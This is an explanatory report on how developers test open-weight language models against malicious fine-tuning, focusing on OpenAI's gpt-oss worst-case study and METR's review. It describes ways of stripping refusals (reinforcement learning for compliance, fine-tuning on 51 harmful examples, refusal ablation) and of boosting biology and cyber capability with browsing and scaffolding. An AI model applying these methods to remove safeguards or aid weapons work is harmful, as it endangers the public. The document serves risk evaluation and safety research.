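# Safety margins between the fine-tuning an evaluator can test and what a determined attacker could reach

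## Why can a fine-tuning test understate what an attacker will reach?

In AI model testing, a safety margin is the gap a developer keeps between the most dangerous performance it has measured in a model and the level it considers unacceptable. Developers keep this margin because attackers may work harder on the model than the developer's testers did. It matters most for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers (billions of them in a large language model) that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to an input. Anyone who has them can run the model on private machines, out of the developer's sight, and modify it, including by training it further.

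Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, and two forms of it matter here. In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer collects requests paired with the answers the model should give, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make such answers more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a grader (often a program or another model) scores each attempt, and the algorithm makes higher-scoring approaches more likely. Because reinforcement learning needs no worked answers, it suits tasks where success is easier to check than to demonstrate, such as breaking into a practice computer.

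Most developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and for open-weight releases they have often estimated possible harm by reporting how reliably the model refuses. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's study of its own open-weight model gpt-oss, points out that this method covers only the released version, while a determined attacker will use a modified one. On one set of written questions about biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored 0.0 because it refused to answer, so the score did not measure what the model knew. After further training, the same model scored above the human experts.

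In a fine-tuning test, the developer plays the attacker, carries out malicious fine-tuning (further training meant to strip refusals or raise dangerous capabilities) and measures the result. The test can understate what an attacker will reach because it has a limited budget, which some attackers will exceed. Such tests are also rare. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a 2026 survey of the field, names gpt-oss as the only frontier open-weight model its authors knew of with published results from adversarial fine-tuning before release.

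### Removing refusals and adding capability

Malicious fine-tuning can do two quite different things to a model. It can make the model willing to use what it already knows, or it can teach the model something new. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, offer a measure that helps to keep these apart. They estimate a model's "effective dangerous capabilities" as a product:

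effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of questions the model gets right on a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction. The questions are harmless, so models rarely refuse them, and the researchers record the most probable answer letter even when the model would otherwise have refused. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests, from a separate set, that the model answers. The "safety gap" is the difference in accuracy multiplied by compliance before and after someone removes the safeguards.

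They applied the measure to Meta's Llama-3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Accuracy on the biology questions rose with model size, from about 55 per cent to about 85 per cent, and removing the safeguards barely changed it. But most of the original models complied with fewer than 5 per cent of the dangerous requests, while the modified ones complied with up to 95 per cent. One method of removing the safeguards was supervised fine-tuning on just 51 harmful requests with compliant answers.

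Using the ends of those ranges as an illustration, not as the result for any one model, raising compliance increases the product far more than raising accuracy. At 85 per cent accuracy and 5 per cent compliance, the product is about 0.04. Raising compliance to 95 per cent increases it to about 0.81, nineteen times as much, though the model has learned no biology. If an attacker then taught the model enough to answer every question correctly, the product would rise to 0.95, a gain of less than a fifth.

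That last comparison needs some care because accuracy cannot exceed 100 per cent, which limits the second gain. A multiple-choice test also does not cover much of what a weapons project would need. A gain of a few points on a harder test, such as finding the error in a failed laboratory procedure, might matter more than the whole gain from 85 to 100. Dombrowski and colleagues call their measure a proxy and note that it could also be too high, if models do worse on dangerous questions than on the harmless ones used in their place.

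Once fine-tuning has made a model comply with nearly everything, a state laboratory can do no better than a hobbyist at removing refusals. An evaluator can therefore test refusal removal almost fully by building a helpful-only model (a version trained not to refuse) and measuring it. Capability training has no such limit, because more data, longer training or a better method might always add something. A safety margin mostly has to cover these further capability gains.

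Even removing a model's refusals can make it look less capable than it is, if the method damages the model. Fine-tuning on the small datasets typically lowered the Llama models' answer quality on harmless trivia by 10 to 30 percentage points. The other method, refusal ablation, needs no training and left answer quality about the same. It finds the direction in which the model's internal activity differs between harmful and harmless prompts, then edits the weights so that the model can no longer produce activity along that direction. A tester who used only fine-tuning could mistake the damage it caused for a lack of ability.

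*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that the choice of training method does not determine whether training draws out existing behaviour or creates new behaviour. Supervised fine-tuning on good enough demonstrations can teach a model behaviour it would never have produced by itself, while reinforcement learning under tight constraints may only amplify what the model could already do. So an evaluator who has used a powerful method cannot assume they have found everything that an attacker with more resources would find.

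### What the attacker has to spend

An attacker budget is the set of resources that an assessment assumes an attacker has. Developers often leave it vague. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reviews the published safety policies of twelve frontier developers. Their descriptions of attackers range from labels such as "well-resourced" to a fairly exact profile from the coding-AI company Magic, which assumes a malicious actor at the level of a talented computer science undergraduate, with three months and $1 million of compute. Some policies describe no actor at all, so nobody can check whether a test was realistic. An evaluator can have more of one resource than an attacker and less of another, so it helps to consider each part of the budget separately.

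A large laboratory can spend more on compute than nearly any criminal group, but perhaps not more than a government or a rival company. It also has to stop its fine-tuning test before release, whereas *A Few Steps Further* (2026) points out that the attacker chooses how long to train afterwards. There is a rough limit to the compute worth worrying about. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) observes that an attacker with far greater resources could train its own harmful model, which would make the released one matter less.

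Laboratories can pay specialists to write training data that a lone attacker could never assemble, but states may have even better data. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which works through an argument that a model is incapable of serious cyberattacks, gives the example of a private database of software vulnerabilities that evaluators cannot access.

A fine-tuning test can understate what an attacker will reach because the attacker may have more expertise than the evaluator. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, think evaluators can probably outdo amateurs but might not match nation states. They add that the abilities of state programmes are classified, so evaluators cannot tell how large the shortfall is. Expertise also varies by field, so a laboratory's engineers may know more about training models than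 any attacker but much less about growing viruses.

A fine-tuning test can understate what an attacker will reach if the attacker has better tools. These include training software and the scaffolding around a model, meaning programs that let it run code, search, or check its own work. Better scaffolding alone can greatly raise a score. Barnett and Thiergart cite a 2024 case in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 per cent of the memory-overflow flaws in a benchmark. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71 per cent on a single attempt and 100 per cent when it could try repeatedly. Its weights had not changed between the two results, so the original testers had under-measured it. A laboratory may have better training tools than any attacker on the day of release, but later attackers can use whatever researchers have published since.

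The evaluator nearly always has less time than the attacker. A laboratory with excellent tools may have only weeks to use them before a launch, while an attacker has as long as the model remains worth attacking. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, points out that an open model can become much more dangerous as training and scaffolding methods improve, and that no test team can substitute for the entire machine-learning research community. Some would-be attackers, however, have less time or patience than the laboratory.

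A fine-tuning test can understate what an attacker will reach if it gives the model fewer tries than the attacker will. Evaluators often report pass@k, the share of tasks a model solves at least once in k tries. If a model has a 2 per cent chance of solving a task on each try, and the tries are independent, it has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one success in five tries and about an 87 per cent chance in a hundred. Zhang asks whether pass@5 or pass@100 better matches the time and money a given attacker can sustain, and the answer depends on the attacker. Someone probing software on a private machine can retry at little expense and will make more than five tries. Someone following a laboratory protocol loses materials and weeks of time with each failure, so pass@100 may overstate the danger from that attacker, and even five tries may be more than they can manage.

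A fine-tuning test can understate what an attacker will reach if its budget matches only the typical attacker's, because weaker attackers can use what stronger ones publish. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) expects that many users will lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) sort attackers into four tiers, from ordinary users up to actors with resources comparable to a developer's team. They stress that the tiers interact, because a professional team can strip or retrain a model once and publish the result for ordinary users to download. The test budget should therefore match that of the strongest group likely to publish its work or to use the model itself.

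The EU's code of practice for AI developers, as quoted in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), requires elicitation (the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can) to match the capabilities of potential misusers. It does not set a numerical margin. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adopts much the same aim but acknowledges that some further improvement is always possible, so there is no clear point at which a tester has done enough.

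### The decision rule

If testing has to stop short, the developer needs some allowance for the remainder. Let S be the score the model reached in the strongest test, T the score at which the developer would withhold release, and m the safety margin, all on the same scale. The release passes only if

S + m < T

Suppose a model scores 41 after the evaluator's fine-tuning, and the threshold is 54. The model passes only if the margin added for a stronger attacker is under 13 points. If the developer judges that no plausible attacker will add more than 8 points, the highest expected score is 49, and the developer releases the weights. If someone later adds 15 points, the modified model scores 56, which is over the threshold, and the developer may never find out.

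The subtraction is simple, but its inputs are hard to determine. Most published thresholds are written in words, such as "meaningful counterfactual uplift to novice actors" in OpenAI's framework for biology, so someone must first decide which benchmark score matches the description. The right m also depends on how S was measured. A success proves that a model can do at least that much, while a failure may only mean that the tester went about it badly, which is why Barnett and Thiergart hold that evaluations give lower bounds on capability and never upper ones. A low S from a hurried test therefore calls for a larger m than the same S from a thorough one. *Frontier Lag* (2026) similarly argues that when an academic paper reports a capability score without the elicitation method, the score describes only a test configuration.

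Barnett and Thiergart do leave an opening, however. For misuse, the evaluator needs to bound only what human attackers can get out of the model, which may be well short of everything latent in it. Assessors have three ways of trying to estimate that remainder:

- They can measure the score at several levels of computation, fit a curve, and read off what a larger budget would buy.
- They can engage an expert team at least as capable as the attackers they fear (a "bounding adversary", in Redwood Research's phrase) and treat its best result as the limit.
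- They can add a buffer chosen largely by judgement, a device that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found one developer relying on without enough detail to show that it was wide enough.

### Why the error costs more with open weights

If a developer hosts a model on its own servers and lets customers query it, the developer can respond to an underestimate of m by tightening its filters, closing accounts, or withdrawing the model. It can also re-run its tests whenever a new attack method appears, so each estimate only has to hold until the next test. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI, in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), therefore treat a model with dangerous capabilities and strong refusals as possibly fit for restricted hosted access and clearly unfit for open release. Attackers may still be able to fine-tune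 a hosted model, either by stealing its weights or by using a service that lets customers fine-tune.

Once the weights are public, the developer can't apply any of these remedies to the copies. Tse and colleagues conclude that an open-weight model should count as crossing a misuse threshold at a lower measured capability than a hosted one, which here means a larger m or a lower T. Setting m too high is also easier to correct than setting it too low, because a developer can test further and publish the weights later but can't recall them once they are public.

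Waiting to release weights means forgoing research, outside scrutiny and private local use. An underestimate also does less harm when equally capable weights are already available, or when a model is so large that few attackers can afford to run and fine-tune it. Tse and colleagues accept these points and recommend intermediate steps for borderline models. Their example is GLM-5.3, which Z.AI released in stages. It first let vetted security partners examine the model, then broadened hosted access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. A staged release gives the evaluator more time, usually its scarcest resource, while the decision is still reversible.

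## How hard did OpenAI attack gpt-oss before releasing it?

OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August 2025 in two sizes, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, and published its worst-case study the same day. In the study, which later appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, Wallace and colleagues attacked only the larger model. That model has about 117 billion parameters, but OpenAI's safety and performance document for the release, *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), states that it fits on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor. An attacker therefore needs little hardware to run it, though considerably more to train it.

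The researchers tested whether further training could bring the model up to High capability in biology or cybersecurity. High is the threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks. The framework also tracks AI self-improvement, a model's ability to speed up AI research, but the researchers ran no malicious fine-tuning for it. They judged gpt-oss to be far from High in that area, and thought a little extra training was unlikely to change much because its training had already included so many software and research tasks.

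### The assumed attacker and the actual attack

Wallace and colleagues assume an attacker who understands machine learning, has strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning, can collect specialist data, and can spend a seven-figure sum in US dollars on compute. This attacker lacks the expertise and compute to build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, but can do substantial extra training on a finished one. The low end of the attacker's budget, $1 million, matches that of the undergraduate in Magic's safety policy, but the attacker is far more skilled.

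The team attacked gpt-oss with the training software that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering). They ran gpt-oss at its highest reasoning setting throughout. They probably had better training tools than the attacker they were simulating would have, but they acknowledge that the test was less generous with data and scaffolding.

The seven-figure sum is an assumption about the attacker. Wallace and colleagues never report how much compute their runs used, in dollars or in chip-hours. One chart plots biology scores against training steps, but readers can't convert steps into dollars without knowing the cost per step, so they can't tell whether OpenAI spent $50,000 or $5 million. OpenAI says in its card that it leaves cost estimates for later work.

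It is still possible to get a sense of the assumed budget. OpenAI reports that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100-hours, where an H100-hour is one hour's use of an H100, an Nvidia chip for AI data centres. Rental prices vary with the provider and the contract, so the two prices here are round numbers for illustration, not market quotations:

| Price per H100-hour | What $1 million buys | Share of gpt-oss-120b's training | Cost of the whole training run |
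|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 500,000 hours | 24% | $4.2 million |
| $4 | 250,000 hours | 12% | $8.4 million |

Even at the higher price, $1 million would pay for an attack about an eighth as large as the original training, which is a lot of fine-tuning. The last column is a bigger problem for the threat model, which assumes that attackers can't build a gpt-oss themselves. At either price, the whole training run costs a seven-figure sum, so an attacker near the top of the assumed range could rent enough chips to repeat it. Renting the chips would not be enough, because the 2.1 million hours leave out staff and data, and probably failed experiments too. But the assumption then depends more on attackers lacking expertise than on their lacking compute.

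### Removing the refusals

Wallace and colleagues first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing, using an extra stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. After slightly adjusting the training settings, they found refusal rates near 0 per cent and no loss on general benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

OpenAI's method therefore seems to have largely avoided the damage that FAR.AI's cheap fine-tuning did to the Llama models. The team could also use the resulting helpful-only model as a baseline for measuring how much any later training added.

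### The biology run

To raise the model's biological capability, the team combined training with a web browser and training on specialist data. The released gpt-oss could already browse, but the team trained it to search and read in the middle of its reasoning because earlier OpenAI work had found that browsing substantially raised biology scores. The data came from public biology datasets, OpenAI's internal collections (some built with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with biosecurity expertise), and the browsing tasks behind OpenAI's Deep Research product. The team also made a synthetic dataset for protocol debugging (finding the mistake in a laboratory procedure). Early experiments had shown that gpt-oss trailed human experts most on this skill.

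Wallace and colleagues note that a novice probably lacks the expertise to build some of these datasets. They consider this a strength of the study, because OpenAI defines High capability in biology by how much a model would help a novice.

They then measured the model on four internal tests:

- Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting is a multiple-choice test of know-how that people usually pick up only by working in the field.
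- Gryphon Free Response asks for long written answers about biological threats, which another language model grades against a rubric.
- ProtocolQA asks for short answers identifying errors in published laboratory protocols.
- TroubleshootingBench does the same with 52 protocols that scientists wrote up from their own work and that are not available online.

The model scores below are percentages from a third-party summary of Wallace and colleagues' charts, so differences of a point or two deserve little weight. The expert scores come from the paper and the model card.

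| | Tacit Knowledge | Gryphon Free Response | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss before the attack | 68.0 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| Refusals removed | 67.0 | 62.5 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| Refusals removed, with browsing | 75.4 | 66.9 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| Refusals removed, with browsing and extra biology data | 75.7 | 71.5 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 68.7 | 74.4 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
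| Kimi K2 | 74.6 | 66.6 | 15.4 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 67.8 | 76.8 | 22.1 | 16.7 |
| OpenAI o3, refusals removed, with browsing | 76.9 | 72.0 | 39.2 | 32.2 |
| Human experts | 63 (80th percentile), 80 (consensus) | about 20 | 42 (median), 54 (higher baseline) | 36.4 (80th percentile) |

Most of the large gains came from making the model willing to answer and giving it a browser. Removing refusals raised the Gryphon Free Response score from 0 to 62.5, and browsing added about 8 points on Tacit Knowledge. The extra biology data added 0.3 to 4.6 points, depending on the test. On ProtocolQA, the whole attack raised the score by less than 2 points.

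So the smallest gains came from the part of the attack meant to teach the model more biology, which is the part a safety margin mostly has to cover. The scores fit two explanations. gpt-oss may have had little more to gain from this kind of training, or the data may have been too scarce or too narrow, in which case an attacker with better data would have got much further.

#### Against human experts

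The fine-tuned model scored far above the expert baseline on Gryphon Free Response, but so did every other model in the comparison once it answered, so that test no longer separates strong models from weak ones. The fine-tuned model scored between the two expert baselines on Tacit Knowledge and well below the experts on both protocol-debugging tests.

The argument for release relied heavily on these last two tests. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models and one of the study's outside reviewers, noted that o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology evaluations, all except ProtocolQA. OpenAI had judged o3 to be close to but below High. If a model also beat the baseline on ProtocolQA, this set of tests would provide little evidence that it was below the threshold.

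We can treat the expert scores as T and the fine-tuned model's score as S in the rule S + m < T. On ProtocolQA, the room for a stronger attacker is then about 26 points if T is 54 and about 14 if T is the median expert's 42. On TroubleshootingBench it is about 11 points. On Tacit Knowledge it is about 4 points if T is the consensus baseline, but the model already scores 13 points above the 80th-percentile expert. OpenAI calls such baselines "indicative" and decides on the evidence as a whole, so none of these margins is decisive on its own. But neither the paper nor the card gives a value for m, and the margin can be comfortable or nonexistent depending on the test chosen.

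#### Against other models

The fine-tuned gpt-oss trailed o3 by about 11 points on ProtocolQA and 6 or 7 on TroubleshootingBench, and roughly matched it on the other two tests. The outside reviews are relevant to a separate question, whether o3 is a good baseline given that OpenAI had placed it below High.

The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, but the comparison favored it because Wallace and colleagues didn't fine-tune the rival models or give them the same tools. They therefore also compared the rivals with the original gpt-oss without browsing, and found that on most tests at least one rival scored at or near its level. The exception was TroubleshootingBench, where both the original and the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat all three rivals by statistically significant margins.

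Because OpenAI attacked its own model harder than DeepSeek's, the study probably overstates the marginal risk of gpt-oss (the risk a release adds to that from models already available). The unequal treatment doesn't make the study any more cautious about absolute risk, which depends on how capable gpt-oss itself can become.

#### SecureBio's tests

OpenAI also worked with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks from new technology. Wallace and colleagues report that, averaged across four automated tests, the fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss scored similarly to o3 and about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. To test R1 with browsing, they used Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial product apparently built on R1.

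According to the third-party summary of the charts, the fully trained gpt-oss scored 53.6 on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, compared with 49.0 for o3, and 48.8 on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, compared with 47.5 for o3. On World-Class Biology, which covers knowledge that only a few specialists have, it scored 47.9 and o3 scored 54.8. The summary's figures for the fourth test, on virology, are doubtful because including them shrinks gpt-oss's average lead over DeepSeek R1 with browsing to about 1 point, which contradicts the paper.

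The extra biology data made almost no difference on these outside tests. With browsing alone, the model had scored 54.2, 48.5 and 49.6. After the biology training, two scores were slightly lower and one was slightly higher. Some of the small gains on OpenAI's internal tests may therefore reflect practice on similar questions more than broader improvement in biology, though noise could also explain the difference.

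In addition to automated scoring, SecureBio had people probe the model by hand. OpenAI reports that the model was generally better than an unmodified DeepSeek R1-0528 but worse than o3 in "overall reliability and depth".

### The cyber run

For cybersecurity, the team trained gpt-oss on capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which a player breaks into a program or computer to recover a hidden piece of text called the flag.

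Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 challenges that were high-school level, college level or unrated. The challenges covered cryptography, web applications, reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code) and other skills. The model worked in an isolated environment with a command line and common security tools. It could also browse the web, so the researchers blocked sites that carried solutions and any page that contained the correct flag. They used the model's score on Cybench, a separate public set of challenges, to decide when to stop training, and kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

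The training appeared to raise the score on professional challenges slightly, but the new score was within the old one's confidence interval, so the improvement may be due to chance. In OpenAI's model card, the fine-tuned model scored 3 percentage points below o3. Both scores are pass@12, meaning each model had twelve tries at every challenge.

OpenAI also tested the models on five cyber ranges, which are small simulated networks where an attacker has to chain several steps together. It rated four easy and one medium. Without help, every model, including the fine-tuned gpt-oss and o3, scored 0 per cent on all five. Wallace and colleagues had no human baseline here but expect a security professional could solve every range and most of the challenges.

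A score of zero is strong evidence that the model, as tested, could not carry out a whole operation by itself, but poor evidence of how far it was from doing so. A model that fails at the last step of every range scores 0, just like one that fails at the first step, even though it is closer to succeeding after a better attack.

### Why the cyber training gained so little

Removing refusals and adding a browser had raised the biology scores most, but neither helped much in the cyber tests. Wallace and colleagues report that the original gpt-oss never refused in these tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Even after training with the browser, the model made no attempt to browse in 74 per cent of cases, and browsing turned up something that advanced the task in only 4 per cent.

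That left training on the challenges themselves. The researchers found that most of the model's failures came from general weaknesses in carrying out long tasks, and few were specific to security. It wasted time on slow commands, misunderstood its tools' time limits, made errors in calling them, ignored hints, and abandoned promising approaches too early. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on such general skills, so the researchers were not surprised that a few hundred security exercises added little.

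OpenAI's other methods included training gpt-oss on successful solutions from an internal forerunner of o3, and having gpt-oss propose several next steps and pick the best. None added more than four percentage points. OpenAI also estimated what many more repeated attempts would achieve, which belongs with the evidence on scaling.

If gpt-oss lacks general competence at long tasks, the small improvement is reassuring, because a richer attacker who repeats the same training will also gain little. But several of the failures look fixable without changing the model. A small program around the model could tell it how long a command may run, correct malformed tool calls, or restart an attempt that it gave up too soon. An attacker with good software engineers would probably try these repairs before paying for more reinforcement learning. The study shows that training on more security exercises helped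 little, but it provides much less evidence about the gains from better engineering.

The result also comes from a model released in August 2025. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that capture-the-flag scores rose from 27 per cent for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76 per cent for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. Those models are hosted, but open-weight models have improved too. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, performed similarly on narrow cyber tasks to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from four months earlier. A model that is better at long tasks might gain far more from security training than gpt-oss did, so an evaluator can't assume that a newer model would also gain little.

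### Where the paper and the model card differ

OpenAI described the same tests in two documents, which don't fully agree, partly because they used different versions of the model. Wallace and colleagues ran all their evaluations on a near-final checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved shortly before training ended), while the model card uses the release version. They say the two versions have similar capabilities but the numbers are not exactly comparable. An attacker would start from the released weights, so the study relies on the last part of training having changed little.

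The documents also rank the models differently on Tacit Knowledge. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beats o3 by one point in the paper's text, but o3 scores highest in the card. The summary of the paper's charts also puts o3 ahead, by about a point. Some of the study's confidence intervals are several points wide, so the result is best read as a tie. Little should therefore depend on whether gpt-oss beat o3 on one biology test or on none.

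On the cyber ranges, Wallace and colleagues write that all models scored 0 per cent unless they received hints, which implies that some succeeded with hints. OpenAI states in the card that no model solved any scenario even with hints. This discrepancy matters for the safety margin because if a model can succeed when given a rough plan, an attacker who can supply that plan could use it.

A smaller mismatch concerns the 54 per cent baseline on ProtocolQA. The paper describes it as the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, and the card describes it as the experts' consensus score. The threshold can't be interpreted properly until OpenAI says which of the two it measured.

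### The release decision

Wallace and colleagues did not make the decision, and they say that they do not make a final judgement of the risk in their paper, since it also depends on threat models and the available safeguards. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and, according to OpenAI, concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, even after robust fine-tuning with the company's own training tools.

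OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology, and decided that it would not. It had mainly been comparing gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, but Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out partway through the work, and OpenAI concluded that they had roughly caught up with gpt-oss. This made the release easier to justify, although gpt-oss itself had not changed.

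In the August 2025 version of the paper, Wallace and colleagues wrote that the results "contributed to our decision to release the model". In the abstract of the ICLR version, they instead wrote that the results led them to believe that the net new harm from the release is limited. The later wording emphasizes marginal risk. In the paper, they warn against relying on marginal risk alone, because a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, could bring open models to High capability without any single release standing out.

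### Why the researchers think they may have undershot

Wallace and colleagues give three reasons why a stronger attack might have drawn more capability out of gpt-oss. One is that their training sets were fairly small and covered the relevant skills unevenly. For cybersecurity, they had plenty of cryptography puzzles but no real zero-days, which are software flaws still unknown to the software's makers.

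OpenAI also gave the model only simple scaffolding, such as a browser or a command line. It cites earlier work in which more elaborate scaffolding improved performance, for example by having one agent track the plan and assign tasks to others. Specialist software or a combination of several models might also help. Given how gpt-oss failed in the cyber tests, the simple scaffolding may be the most serious gap in that part of the study, and it is also one of the easiest for an attacker to fill.

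Their remaining concern is knowledge the model lacks. OpenAI had filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's original training data and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets. Reinforcement learning mostly improves how a model reasons with what it knows, so an attacker might gain more by training the model on the documents OpenAI left out.

To look for signs of this, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced in the same way. After they removed o4-mini's refusals, the two models performed about equally well on biology. They tentatively suggest that extra biology training of this kind may not bring quick gains. But the comparison mainly concerns the halved datasets. It doesn't show what would happen if someone restored the hazardous documents that the filter had removed,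 which they still list as a possible source of further capability.

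## What did outside reviewers find missing from the gpt-oss study?

Before running the main experiments on gpt-oss, OpenAI asked three outside parties to criticise its method: METR, SecureBio, and Daniel Kang, a computer scientist who has co-written several studies of AI agents that exploit software flaws. METR later published an account of the review, and OpenAI listed its responses in an appendix to the model card. The two accounts mostly agree, except that METR is much less satisfied with the threshold.

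### What the reviewers saw

METR says OpenAI shared an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of a maliciously fine-tuned model taking the tests. The results in the draft and the transcripts came from o4-mini, because OpenAI had rehearsed the attack on that model. The reviewers also had an hour to question the researchers.

The reviewers were judging a plan, so their advice could still change the experiment. But they could not respond to problems in the real run, such as the cyber model's trouble with slow commands and malformed tool calls.

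OpenAI also limited what the reviewers could recommend. Each recommendation had to improve the elicitation of dangerous capabilities or add an evaluation, be relevant to catastrophic risk, and be feasible for OpenAI to carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. METR did not assess gpt-oss's overall capabilities or judge whether OpenAI should release the weights.

A limit of fourteen business days suits a launch schedule but excludes a lot of work. Collecting real zero-days to train on would probably take longer, as would further pretraining on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out, or a trial of whether novices do better in a laboratory with the model's help. A reviewer who thought one of these was the study's biggest gap could not have recommended it under that limit.

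METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI's approval of its published text. It reports that its conclusions did not change, but it made one material edit at OpenAI's request. In the passage on OpenAI's criteria for High capability, METR had mentioned differences between the published paper and an earlier draft. OpenAI considers its drafts confidential and asked METR to remove this. To its credit, METR disclosed the edit. But the edit affected the criticism METR pressed hardest, and readers can't tell whether the draft was more or less specific about the criteria.

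### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI counts 22 recommendations from the three reviewers and reports that it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers had marked as high urgency. METR made 17 recommendations, six of them high urgency. It writes that OpenAI claimed to have incorporated nine of the 17, but METR's own tally comes to eight:

| METR's recommendations | High urgency: implemented / made | All: implemented / made |
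|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | 4 / 4 | 5 / 7 |
| Additional evaluations | 1 / 1 | 2 / 6 |
| Mitigations | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 |
| Other information | 0 / 1 | 1 / 3 |
| Total | 5 / 6 | 8 / 17 |

OpenAI's totals are also hard to reconcile with METR's. Subtracting METR's 17 recommendations from OpenAI's total of 22 leaves five for SecureBio and Kang, but subtracting METR's six urgent recommendations from OpenAI's 12 leaves six. Both counts can be right only if some of the reviewers' recommendations overlapped.

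Some of the 11 changes were meant to strengthen the attack. OpenAI added synthetic training data on protocol debugging, checked its training settings with in-house specialists, and tried letting the cyber model choose among several possible next steps. None of these appears to have helped much. Other changes affected only the write-up, such as fuller reporting of refusal rates and of how OpenAI calculated the expert baselines.

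The review's most useful changes may have been to the two tests that mattered most to the case for release. An earlier version of ProtocolQA had overestimated the models, so OpenAI fixed it and retested them all. It also added TroubleshootingBench.

TroubleshootingBench has only 52 questions, so the fine-tuned model's shortfall of about 11 points amounts to between five and six questions. Wallace and colleagues compared the models with only 12 experts, so the 80th-percentile score used as the baseline depends on one or two people. A different dozen biologists could have moved it by several points.

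### The urgent recommendations OpenAI declined

OpenAI does not say which reviewer made which recommendation. METR reports that OpenAI at least partly addressed all six of METR's urgent recommendations, so the three recommendations OpenAI declined probably came from SecureBio or Kang.

One recommendation was to apply best-of-N scaffolding to every evaluation. The model writes N answers, and a judge, which may be the same model, picks the best. OpenAI replied that it had already run some scaffolding experiments and expected little more from rerunning every evaluation. The paper describes such experiments only for cybersecurity, so OpenAI was assuming that the results would carry over to biology.

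A reviewer also wanted OpenAI to drop ProtocolQA from its thresholds, because the test covers real-world troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying that it gave a safety signal no other test provided and that broader changes to its criteria were out of scope for this release. If a model has to match experts on every required test to count as High, keeping ProtocolQA makes that rating less likely, as any extra test would. Without ProtocolQA, TroubleshootingBench would have been the only one of the four internal tests on which the fine-tuned gpt-oss fell clearly short of experts.

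The remaining recommendation concerned attackers who put most questions to a strong hosted model and turn to an open one only when the hosted model refuses. From OpenAI's summary, the reviewer seems to have wanted a score for the two models together, to compare with the hosted model's own score when each refusal counts as zero. OpenAI answered that hosted models already responded to nearly all its test questions, because most are harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones, so the combined score would reveal little about real malicious tasks.

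That is a fair point about the tests, but the danger remains unmeasured. The point also makes gpt-oss's poor protocol debugging less reassuring. If o3 will debug a harmless-looking protocol, an attacker can get that help from o3 and use gpt-oss only for what o3 refuses, unless OpenAI's monitoring detects the pattern.

### The undisclosed threshold

METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria for classifying a model as High, such as which expert baselines it would need to exceed, and for the reasoning behind them. OpenAI said it decides through "a holistic process that includes eval results, threat models, available safeguards, and more". When METR asked again after the paper came out, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them, or how it had registered them. METR counts this request as the one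 urgent recommendation that OpenAI only partly addressed.

Pre-registering a threshold means writing it down before seeing the results, so that nobody can adjust it to fit them. This reassures outsiders only if one of them can check what the developer wrote and when. OpenAI's thresholds may be sensible, but outsiders have no way to know whether they changed. METR would prefer that developers publish their thresholds and not update them for each new model. It recognises that new benchmarks make this difficult, and suggests as a compromise that developers share updated thresholds with the public or with external reviewers before running the tests.

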